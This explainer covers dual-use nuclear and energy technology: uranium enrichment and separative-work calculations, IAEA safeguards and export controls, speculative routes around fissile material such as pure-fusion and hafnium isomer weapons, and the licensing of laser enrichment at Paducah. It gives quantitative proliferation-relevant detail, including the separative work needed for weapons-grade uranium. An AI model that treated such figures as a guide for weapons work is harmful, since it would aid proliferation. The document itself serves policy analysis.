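# Dual-use overlap in energy, materials and nuclear technology

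## What dual use means in nuclear and energy technology

A technology, material or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. The standard example is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the part that releases energy. A company can run centrifuges to make fuel for power stations, and a government can run the same kind of machine to make the explosive material of a bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a fact sheet from an American advocacy group, describes the line between the two uses as hard to draw. Similar overlaps exist in fusion research, the chemistry of explosives and batteries, precision manufacturing and computer simulation. Nuclear fuel has the longest record of treaties and inspections, and much of the vocabulary of dual use comes from that field.

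A state has nuclear latency when its civilian capabilities would shorten its path to a weapon. A centrifuge is dual-use in any country, but latency depends on whether the country has enough centrifuges and people who can run them. Japan and Brazil, neither of which has nuclear weapons, both have domestic companies that enrich uranium on a modest scale, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body.

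A country's nuclear latency, or capacity to build a weapon, is a poor guide to whether it intends to build one. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, the physicist John Holdren considers Iran before the American strikes of June 2025. By the estimates he uses, Iran's centrifuges could have met between two fifths and two thirds of the needs of its one power reactor, which Russia was already supplying with fuel. Holdren suggests Iran may have wanted the centrifuges as a weapon option, as insurance against a Russian cutoff or as a first step towards fuelling future reactors, and he thinks a combination of all three most likely.

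The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, gives "misuse" a narrow legal meaning in its Safeguards Glossary. For most states, it covers the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a site the state has declared. The agency has a separate term, diversion, for taking nuclear material out of peaceful activities to make weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors who find material missing do not have to prove that a bomb programme exists.

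### Fission and fissile material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ only in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits in two, or fissions, releasing a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. Reactor operators hold the average at one to keep the output steady. In a nuclear explosion, the average is well above one and the reaction grows out of control almost instantly.

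Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Slow neutrons almost never split it, and while fast ones sometimes do, it absorbs too many neutrons without splitting.

Physicists call an isotope fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are both fissile. Policy writers often use "fissile material" more narrowly to mean material that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion, chiefly enriched uranium or plutonium. Ordinary reactor fuel contains uranium-235 but is not fissile material in the policy sense, because uranium enriched to below 5 percent cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Most power reactors can run on such low enrichment because water in the core slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily.

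Enrichment is one of two established ways of producing fissile material. It raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost indistinguishable, so every plant to date has relied, directly or indirectly, on the 1.27 percent difference in their mass. All the plants now operating use centrifuges.

The other way starts inside a reactor. When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 through two radioactive decays over hours and days. Any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. Part of this plutonium fissions in place and adds to the reactor's power, and the rest stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive fission products. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and unused uranium from those products. Fuel makers can turn the recovered plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel for civilian reactors,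 but reprocessing also removes the radioactivity that protects the plutonium from anyone who would take it. For that reason, *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a chapter by an expert committee of the US National Academies, rates fuel cycles with reprocessing as a greater proliferation and terrorism risk than cycles in which operators dispose of spent fuel whole.

### How much of the work reactor fuel already contains

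Power reactors are linked to weapons through the plutonium in their spent fuel and the uranium in their fresh fuel.

The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU), which is not a unit of energy, as explained in SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*. According to the World Nuclear Association, the old gaseous diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50.

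An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of depleted leftovers, which engineers call tails. Write f, p and t for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The separative work S, in SWU when the masses are in kilograms, is

S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is the value of a kilogram of uranium, based on how well its isotopes are separated. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches a single isotope. S is the total value of the uranium leaving the plant minus the total value of the uranium entering it. Because no uranium is lost in the process, the masses are F = P·(p − t)/(f − t) and T = F − P.

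Take one tonne of ordinary power-reactor fuel at 5 percent uranium-235, made from natural uranium with tails at 0.25 percent.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V | Mass × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1,000 | 5% | 2.65 | 2,650 |
| Tails | 9,300 | 0.25% | 5.96 | 55,430 |
| Feed | 10,300 | 0.711% | 4.87 | 50,160 |

The work is 2,650 + 55,430 − 50,160, or about 7,900 SWU. The World Nuclear Association also gives 7.9 SWU per kilogram. With tails of 0.20 percent, the plant needs about a kilogram less natural uranium for each kilogram of fuel, but the work rises to 8.9 SWU per kilogram, so operators balance the cost of uranium against the cost of enrichment. A year's fuel for a large reactor takes about 140,000 SWU.

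*A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, shows that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 70 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Going from 5 to 20 percent enrichment takes another 20 percent of the effort, and going from there to weapons grade takes the remaining 10 percent. Holdren's calculation gives 71 percent of the effort for reaching 5 percent enrichment. The exact share depends on the tails assumed, but the general pattern stays the same.

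Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done when it reaches 5 percent uranium-235. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others raises that share to 5 percent and leaves only 133 of the original 993 unwanted atoms, so the plant has far less material to process from then on. Counting atoms only illustrates the pattern; the effort itself is measured in separative work. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives this early concentration of effort as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive and supervise them so tightly. It is also why there is a dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the planned fuel for some advanced reactors, which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. The dispute centres on enrichment above 10 percent.

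The IAEA accounts for nuclear material using a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium (20 percent or above). For uranium below 20 percent, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235. The IAEA warns against confusing these amounts with critical masses, since they allow for losses in processing. Holdren puts a large reactor's yearly fuel at about 20 tonnes, which at 5 percent enrichment contains 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 13 significant quantities. None of that fuel could explode as it is, but inspectors count it because of the enrichment work already done on it.

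### The treaty, the inspectors and the export lists

The legal basis for the counting is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its 191 parties include five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promotes cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy and commits the five to good-faith efforts to disarm. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea claims to have left in 2003. Every non-nuclear-weapon party must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the IAEA accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to detect diversion. The agency strengthened them during the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were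 discovered in some states that already had safeguards agreements. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to give the IAEA more information and wider access, so the agency can look for undeclared material and activities as well as check what states declare. The IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible, and it relies partly on the risk of early detection to deter diversion. Coverage is also uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan apply only to specified items. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

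Export controls cover equipment as well as materials. In 1971 a group of treaty members under the Swiss official Claude Zangger began drawing up a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment that members would export only if the recipient accepted safeguards on the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that has published guidelines since 1978, keeps a similar list and a second one for dual-use items. These are equipment, materials and software that have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. Both groups' rules are agreements among suppliers, and the IAEA belongs to neither group. The second list is harder to apply. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* gives the example of specialised lasers, which laboratories, factories and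 hospitals all buy, so a legitimate order can look like a suspicious one. James Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, judged that the regime had been remarkably successful but was under growing stress, with bleak prospects for reinforcement.

### Material, equipment and knowledge

Civilian work can help a weapons programme through three channels, and the controls just described fit them unequally well.

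The material channel consists of uranium and plutonium themselves. Both are radioactive, and inspectors can weigh and seal them. If a kilogram goes missing, the inventory no longer matches the accounting records. Safeguards were designed around this channel.

Equipment means centrifuges, lasers, reactors, machine tools and their parts. A licensing office can refuse a shipment, but most items on a dual-use list are sold for good reasons, and a machine shipped to a legitimate buyer can end up with someone else.

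Dual-use knowledge consists of physics, designs, computer codes and craft skill. Export lists cover some of it, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls software and "related technology", and secrecy laws cover more. But nobody can inspect what an engineer remembers, and published results cannot be made secret again. Part of this knowledge is tacit, learned by practice and never fully written down, which slows its spread.

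Progress in one channel can lead to progress in another. A better theory of isotope separation adds to knowledge, but someone can use it to build a machine, and that machine can eventually process a significant amount of uranium. This makes it hard to say how much any single civilian advance contributes to weapons capability, and harder still if the advance comes from an AI.

### The superintelligent answerer and its marginal contribution

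Suppose an AI far more capable than people could act on the world only by answering questions. People would ask it for safer reactors, working fusion power, denser batteries and stronger alloys. Which physical-science breakthroughs could it supply without also advancing weapons? It would not ship uranium or sell machines, so any help it gave a weapons programme would start with the knowledge in its answers.

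Today's systems fall well short of it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents given two open-ended research questions did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

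The useful measure of an answer's danger is its marginal contribution, or what it adds to what its recipients could already do or find out. Subject matter alone is a bad guide. An AI that recited the separative-work formula, which concerns enrichment, would add nothing, because the formula is in textbooks and the enrichment company Urenco runs a public calculator. An answer about lasers for eye surgery could help a weapons programme much more if it solved an engineering problem that had stopped everyone else.

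Saving time also matters. According to Acton, the American laser-enrichment programme ran for twenty-seven years and cost more than $2 billion before its owner abandoned it in 1999. An answer that saved someone most of those years would make a large marginal contribution even if all the principles in it were already published.

The size of the contribution also depends on who is asking. An explanation of enrichment would help a state with no enrichment industry but teach little to a state that has one, so it mainly affects horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new holders. An improved method for simulating how materials behave under extreme pressure may mainly affect vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals, because only a country with warheads and a weapons laboratory could do much with it. The answerer would usually not know which kind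 of recipient it had or what that recipient had already worked out, so an estimate of marginal contribution rests partly on guesses about secret programmes.

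## Fissile material as the main barrier, and physics that might bypass it

Governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling fissile material. Their reasoning is the fissile-material chokepoint argument. Physicists published the basic science of nuclear explosions long ago, and nobody can withdraw it, but enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, and the plants that make them are conspicuous. Controlling the material is therefore enough, according to the argument, because a country without it cannot build a bomb, however much physics its scientists know. Arjun Makhijani and Hisham Zerriffi relied on this argument in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998), a report from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American non-profit. They called the acquisition of highly enriched uranium or plutonium the main obstacle to proliferation.

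The argument also assumes that every nuclear explosion has to start with fissile material. People rarely state this premise because it has held since 1945. Even hydrogen bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium to set off fusion. If there were another way to start the explosion, inspectors could account for all the uranium and plutonium in the world and still miss a bomb.

### How well the premises hold

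The basic physics is public, and secrecy did little to contain it even at the start. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, helped the Soviet Union to its first test in 1949, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Soviet scientists would have succeeded without them within another year or two. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that someone who already had the plutonium could make a crude bomb by a method so simple that he would not describe it, as the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Taylor was talking about a device of unpredictable power. A government that wants reliable warheads needs tacit knowledge as well as fissile material.

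The scarcity of fissile material depends on engineering, which improves over time. Nielsen points out that the energy in a bomb is cheap. One kiloton of explosive yield is about 4.2 trillion joules, or 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost a little over $50,000 as electricity at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. By Nielsen's estimate, one later American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton, less than the equivalent electricity, because the energy was already stored in the nuclei and the builders only had to release it. A first-time bomb-maker pays mostly for the plants that make the material and the people who run them. Those costs can fall, as they did when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion.

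Cheaper enrichment is also harder to detect, because the plant uses less power. The IAEA strengthened its safeguards in the 1990s because inspectors had missed undeclared nuclear work.

Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed to have ever had one, and he partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for this. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear weapons and failed. This is decent evidence that controlling fissile material stops groups without state backing. It is weaker evidence that such control stops governments, because a country such as Japan, which enriches its own uranium, has no bomb largely because it has chosen not to build one.

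### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's paper is best known for a thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, then the leading authority on the nucleus, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the idea had led to a bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No such bomb is possible, but nobody in 1933 could have known that.

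In Bostrom's story, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret but cannot. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, and if he tells them why, he spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the American government to close every university physics department, the displaced students and professors will speculate about the reason, and some will guess right. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. The government could instead confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but people will hide some, and modern life depends on all of them. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed even in his optimistic version, which ends with informant networks and police raids on private homes.

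He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and easy to use that, given the world's current weak policing and global governance, the few people willing to cause mass destruction make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but if one person in ten million did, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people, and easy nukes would give each of them the means to do it.

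The harm from a shortcut around fissile material would depend heavily on how easy it made building a bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. A shortcut could therefore remove the fissile-material barrier without destroying civilisation.

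Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens policing and governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nielsen disputes the argument that if a destructive shortcut were easy, it would have happened by accident already, and nobody would be here to discuss it. People have used the same reasoning against ice-nine, a form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all other water it touches. Nielsen replies that there are so many ways to arrange water molecules that billions of years of random motion have tried almost none of them, whereas a person with a deep understanding of water would go straight to the promising arrangements. The fact that nothing has happened by chance is therefore poor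 evidence about what a knowledgeable person could find.

Nielsen's example is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide fire absurd. Once they learned enough chemistry, they would see that magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide and that one good spark might set the sands alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. The example shows that people could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, but it gives no reason to think Earth is one.

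There may be no such shortcut. Sparks, batteries and chemical explosives deliver a few electronvolts to each atom, while the energies that bind nuclei run to millions of electronvolts. Fission gets around this mismatch because neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and the chain reaction supplies its own neutrons. A shortcut would need a comparable mechanism, and physicists have not found one in ninety years of nuclear research. Nielsen answers this kind of confidence with the example of Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, and he was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake shows that experts can be wrong about what is physically possible, but not that they usually are.

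The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects to how people use the thought experiment. He accepts that Bostrom never says our world is vulnerable, but people in the technology industry claim that small groups can do more and more damage, and Hanson has not seen a data series that shows this. He also warns against designing policy around very unlikely extreme cases. Both points are fair, but they matter more to whether governments should adopt mass surveillance than to whether a particular piece of physics exists.

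### Pure-fusion weapons and the test ban

A pure-fusion weapon would be a thermonuclear explosive ignited without a fission explosion. Nobody is known to have built one. Its fuel would be deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) describes as easier to make and less tightly controlled than plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* (Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, 1998), a paper on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, warned that such weapons would bypass the international controls that now verify nonproliferation.

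Peace Magazine's *Pure Fusion Weapons?* describes two obstacles to such weapons. The driver, the machine that compresses and heats the fuel, has to put in less energy than the fusion releases, and it has to be small enough to deliver. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory in California, has since overcome the first obstacle, but even Zerriffi, who wanted to stop its construction, said that lasers cannot be miniaturised into weapons.

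Chemical explosives are compact, but they have fallen far short of the energy needed to ignite fusion. Jones and colleagues describe a 1992 conference where Russian scientists reported that Soviet weapons laboratories had been trying to do this since the early 1950s. The laboratories reached about a tenth of the temperature required. This was a directed search in Nielsen's sense, carried out by state-funded experts in nuclear explosions. Its failure is better evidence against an easy shortcut than the absence of accidents is.

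This research raised a legal question because the treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not mention laboratory fusion. At a 1975 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States had declared that tiny, contained fusion bursts set off by lasers or particle beams did not count as nuclear explosive devices. That reading let Germany and Japan pursue laser fusion. In the 1990s the Clinton administration extended the exemption to "similar experiments" but could not agree on what the phrase covered. The American weapons laboratories argued that if fusion explosions driven by lasers were allowed, those driven by simpler and cheaper devices should be too. Arms controllers replied that some of those devices might be made transportable.

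Jones and von Hippel (1998), in *The question of pure fusion explosions under the CTBT*, asked where the treaty left fusion implosions driven by means other than lasers and particle beams, and whether the research could lead to pure-fusion weapons. They recommended an open review. Until governments had held one and settled a policy, they wanted two limits on such experiments:

- a ban on tritium
- a cap on the number of neutrons produced, equivalent to the energy of about a tenth of a gram of TNT

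Jones and colleagues explained why the tritium ban would hinder researchers little. Deuterium alone gives enough neutrons for measurements but is extremely hard to ignite, and fusion scientists already put off using tritium because its radioactivity requires precautions. They saw no immediate danger of an attractive new weapon, and they thought terrorists would find nerve gas easier to make. They worried that the laboratories had no guidance on work that might conceivably lead to weapons and realistically had no civilian use, since power from explosive-driven fusion would be hopelessly expensive. Hans Bethe, who had led the theory division at Los Alamos during the war, doubted that American research would produce pure-fusion weapons, but he wrote to Clinton in 1997 asking him not to finance work towards them.

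IEER went further, arguing that the treaty already banned laboratory fusion explosions and that the American laser facility and a similar one in France were therefore illegal. It called for a moratorium, mainly on the grounds that once scientists had shown that fusion explosions worked without a fission trigger, the pressure to build weapons would be too strong to resist. IEER and Jones and colleagues disagree about whether energy release alone makes an experiment dangerous. The laser facilities are the problem if it does, but if portability matters more, explosive-driven devices are the ones to restrict, even at far lower yields. The portability view is more persuasive because lasers have not become smaller.

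### The hafnium bomb

Established physics permits pure fusion weapons, but engineers have not achieved one. The hafnium bomb, by contrast, relied on an effect that most nuclear physicists thought did not exist.

A nuclear isomer is a nucleus that holds extra energy and releases it slowly, mostly as gamma rays. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years and stores more energy per gram than chemical explosives but less than fissile material. In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his collaborators reported that they could make it release the energy early. They aimed a dental X-ray machine at a sample of less than a microgram and counted a few percent more gamma rays than usual at two energies. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the excess was less than three standard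 deviations above background, which is weak evidence for a surprising result. Within weeks, the journal that published the paper received three comments pointing out that the effect was about a million times stronger than nuclear theory allowed.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who was then chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked for an outside opinion from JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the Pentagon. His memoir *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* (2007) lists some of his questions: whether the proposed mechanism fitted known physics, whether Collins had shown the effect, and whether anyone could make useful amounts of the isomer within twenty years. The panel answered no to all of them. It called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended a decisive test with a much stronger X-ray source.

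Physicists from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories ran that test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001) reports that their X-rays were more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine's, so a real effect should have given an enormous signal, but they saw none. Collins objected that aluminium in their target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that triggered the decay. The team rebuilt the target without the aluminium and again found nothing in 2002. Collins then said that the new target held too little of the isomer. His own group reported a stronger effect that year, at a synchrotron in Japan. A theorist at Moscow State University soon calculated that the mechanism Collins proposed was many orders of magnitude too weak to explain the effect. James Carroll, who had left the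 Texas collaboration, found no effect in his own experiments. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, concluded in 2002 that the original paper should never have passed peer review.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, continued the work and at the end of 2002 set up a panel to study how to produce the isomer in quantity. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on the panel, asked its chairman to invite a critic to the first meeting, but the chairman refused. DARPA budgeted $30 million for the work over fiscal years 2004 and 2005, then cut the sum roughly in half. *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, records that the armed services committees of both houses recommended against funding the programme in 2005. Zimmerman says that Congress then barred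 the Defense Department from spending money on isomers. The Department of Energy paid for a further triggering experiment, whose results were still unpublished when Zimmerman wrote in 2007. In *Superbomb* (2006), the journalist Sharon Weinberger reported that another hafnium review panel had just met.

The reviews found the weapon impractical even if Collins was right about the triggering. An explosion needs a chain reaction, and Herrmannsfeldt calculated that the gamma rays would lose too much of their energy to the surrounding electrons to sustain one. A slow, controlled release was also impractical, because on Collins's own figures triggering one nucleus would take about 16 million electronvolts of X-rays, more than six times the 2.45 million it would release. Existing accelerators yielded only micrograms of the isomer. Larger amounts would have needed enormously expensive new facilities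 and a way to separate the isomer from ordinary hafnium, which differs from it in mass by less than a thousandth of the difference between uranium-235 and uranium-238.

Supporters of the project also hoped to avoid legal limits, suggesting that test-ban treaties would not cover an isomer bomb because it would use neither fission nor fusion. State Department lawyers dismissed this argument, according to Zimmerman. Physics Today, however, took the view that isomer weapons fell outside existing nonproliferation treaties. Herrmannsfeldt was sure an isomer bomb could not work, but he worried about how countries without nuclear weapons would react to news that the Pentagon was planning one.

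### Whether to ask

If a superintelligent AI could reliably confirm that a nuclear explosion is impossible without fissile material, officials could rely on material controls with more confidence and stop paying for projects like the hafnium bomb. But they would have to believe it. JASON gave the American government a well-argued negative assessment of isomer weapons, and DARPA started two larger isomer programmes anyway, partly because intelligence officials suspected that Russia was ahead.

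Confirming that a shortcut exists would do damage even without a method attached. Every weapons laboratory would learn that the search was worth funding, and understanding would then direct the search as Nielsen describes. He compares such knowledge to the demons of folk tales, which appear when somebody speaks their true name. Confirmation alone could add a lot, because whether a shortcut exists is the one thing outsiders cannot look up. Refusing to answer only when a shortcut exists would reveal that it does. The answerer would therefore have to refuse every such question, and people would no longer be able to learn that a shortcut does not exist, which is useful to know.

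The Soviet fusion experiments and the collapse of the hafnium claims both suggest that present physics offers no simple way around the need for fissile material. That evidence is weaker if the answerer understands far more than the people who searched. Indirect questions also carry risk, because someone who asks only for a cheap, compact way to ignite fusion in a power station is asking how to overcome the same obstacle that has kept pure-fusion weapons from working.

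Nielsen admits that scientists may be tempted to prove that a shortcut around fissile material exists, but he thinks they should resist. Bostrom favours differential technological development, which would put research on detecting secret weapons programmes ahead of research on new explosives. Telling only a trusted government that a shortcut exists would be a gamble, because that government might build the weapon. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the chain reaction in 1939, the United States responded by building the bomb.

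## Laser enrichment of uranium

Physicists know of no way to set off a nuclear explosion without fissile material, but engineers keep finding cheaper ways to make it. Centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion for enriching uranium, and lasers may be next. Governments and companies have worked on laser enrichment for about half a century, and one company now has a US licence for a commercial plant.

Laser enrichment separates uranium isotopes by the light they absorb, whereas centrifuges separate them by mass. Atoms and molecules absorb light only at particular frequencies, which differ very slightly between uranium-235 and uranium-238, partly because the isotopes differ in mass. A finely tuned laser can therefore add energy to one isotope while adding little to the other. The energised uranium then behaves differently from the rest, so equipment can separate the two.

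### The state programmes and SILEX

By 2010, teams in more than twenty countries had tried laser enrichment, and most had given up because of the technical difficulties, according to an article from the American Physical Society (APS). The American government's programme ended in 1999. In Raizen and Slakey's *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, a written debate from 2012, the physicist Mark Raizen attributes the failures mainly to the cost and complexity of the lasers.

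The IAEA found that Iraq and South Korea once had covert laser programmes, according to *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* in The National Interest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Iran has worked on lasers since the 1970s and has not shared its results.

The surviving method, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), came from the Australian company Silex Systems. In 1999 American agencies wrote a proliferation assessment to support bringing the technology into the United States. Francis Slakey, Raizen's opponent in the debate and then a public affairs official at APS, quotes the agencies' concession that a laser plant "might be easier to build without detection" than other kinds. The agencies also thought SILEX was likely to renew interest in lasers among countries looking for an easier route to weapons material. The government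 let the technology in anyway, and Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), then controlled by General Electric and Hitachi, took on commercialising it.

### The physicists' petition

In 2010 Slakey and Cohen argued in *Nature* that enrichment was becoming so cheap and small-scale that satellites would hardly be able to detect it, and that the benefits did not justify the risk. Linda Cohen, of the University of California, Irvine, estimated the benefit at no more than about $2 a month for each American household, according to UCI News' *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*. She thought the saving was too small to affect how much nuclear power was built.

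That November APS petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, to make every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence assess the proliferation risks of its plant. APS wanted them to consider questions such as whether someone could easily alter the design to divert material, whether anyone could build and run such a plant undetected, and whether the technology had unique parts whose purchase would reveal that someone was building one. The commission heard from 2,389 people and groups. Most sent identical emails in support, the commission also received fifty supporting letters, and only two commenters were opposed.

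The NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) explains why the commission refused to require such assessments from companies. Companies have no access to intelligence, so the NRC thought their assessments would be of little value. The State Department and other agencies do, and they had already assessed SILEX. The NRC also denied that any new technology was too small or too efficient to detect. GLE's proposed plant in North Carolina would need nearly 100 acres and a main building of about 600,000 square feet. It would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant and take up a third to a half less space.

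A hidden enrichment plant could be much smaller than a commercial one. Making 30 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, enough for at least one weapon, takes about 6,000 SWU by the standard formula. The North Carolina plant was to have a capacity of 6 million SWU a year, a thousand times as much. The physicists worried that somebody would copy the technology on the smaller scale.

APS had also warned that commercial success might encourage proliferators. The NRC replied that it had no role in encouraging or discouraging a technology, and that it did not consider whether a licence would show the technology to be viable. This left the question to the executive branch, whose agencies had expected SILEX to revive interest in lasers. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records that the commissioners approved the refusal but told their staff to keep checking whether the rules could meet new proliferation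 challenges.

GLE had commissioned its own assessment but did not publish it. An expert who was allowed to read it reported that it was seven pages long, including three pages of biographies of its authors. Acton told The National Interest that a four-page analysis was "insulting". He thought it crazy to commercialise SILEX before anyone had done a proper study, though he was not necessarily against the technology and thought such a study might well come out in its favour.

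The NRC licensed the plant in September 2012, before it turned down the petition. GLE never built it. In *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?*, Matthew Wald attributes this to market conditions after the 2011 Fukushima accident. GLE gave up the licence in January 2021, during a change of ownership that left Silex with 51 percent of the company and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco with 49 percent, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*.

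### The plant at Paducah

The project revived with a plan to re-enrich waste from American diffusion plants. These tails still held a lot of uranium-235, in some cases 0.3 to 0.4 percent, or about half the concentration in natural uranium. In 2016 GLE agreed to buy about 200,000 tonnes of them from the Department of Energy. It plans to enrich them to the natural level of 0.7 percent at a site in Paducah, Kentucky, next to a closed diffusion plant, and to make reactor fuel there later.

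GLE began testing the process on a large scale in May 2025 and announced success that autumn, as World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025) reports. The company said the results made it confident it could deploy the process commercially. It planned to make hundreds of kilograms of low-enriched uranium by the end of the year. An outside firm confirmed that the process had reached level six on the Department of Energy's technology readiness scale. Work on level seven, which involves full-scale production equipment, was still under way in 2026, according to Silex Systems' *Global Laser Enrichment*.

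GLE finished applying for the Paducah licence in June 2025. In September 2026, before construction, Cameco agreed to buy everything the plant produces. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment to exclusively sell uranium enriched in Paducah* (2026) puts the cost of the plant at $1.76 billion and reports that GLE hopes to start production by 2030. An environmental group and local residents contested the licence, mainly over the plant's effects on land and water and the legality of the tails deal, but a licensing panel ruled that they lacked standing.

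The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026, after a sixteen-month review. It allows GLE up to 6 million SWU a year, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), and the planned products contain up to 8 percent uranium-235. GLE has not yet made a final decision to invest. Silex also lists HALEU enriched to as much as about 20 percent as a possible later product, which would be much closer to weapons grade.

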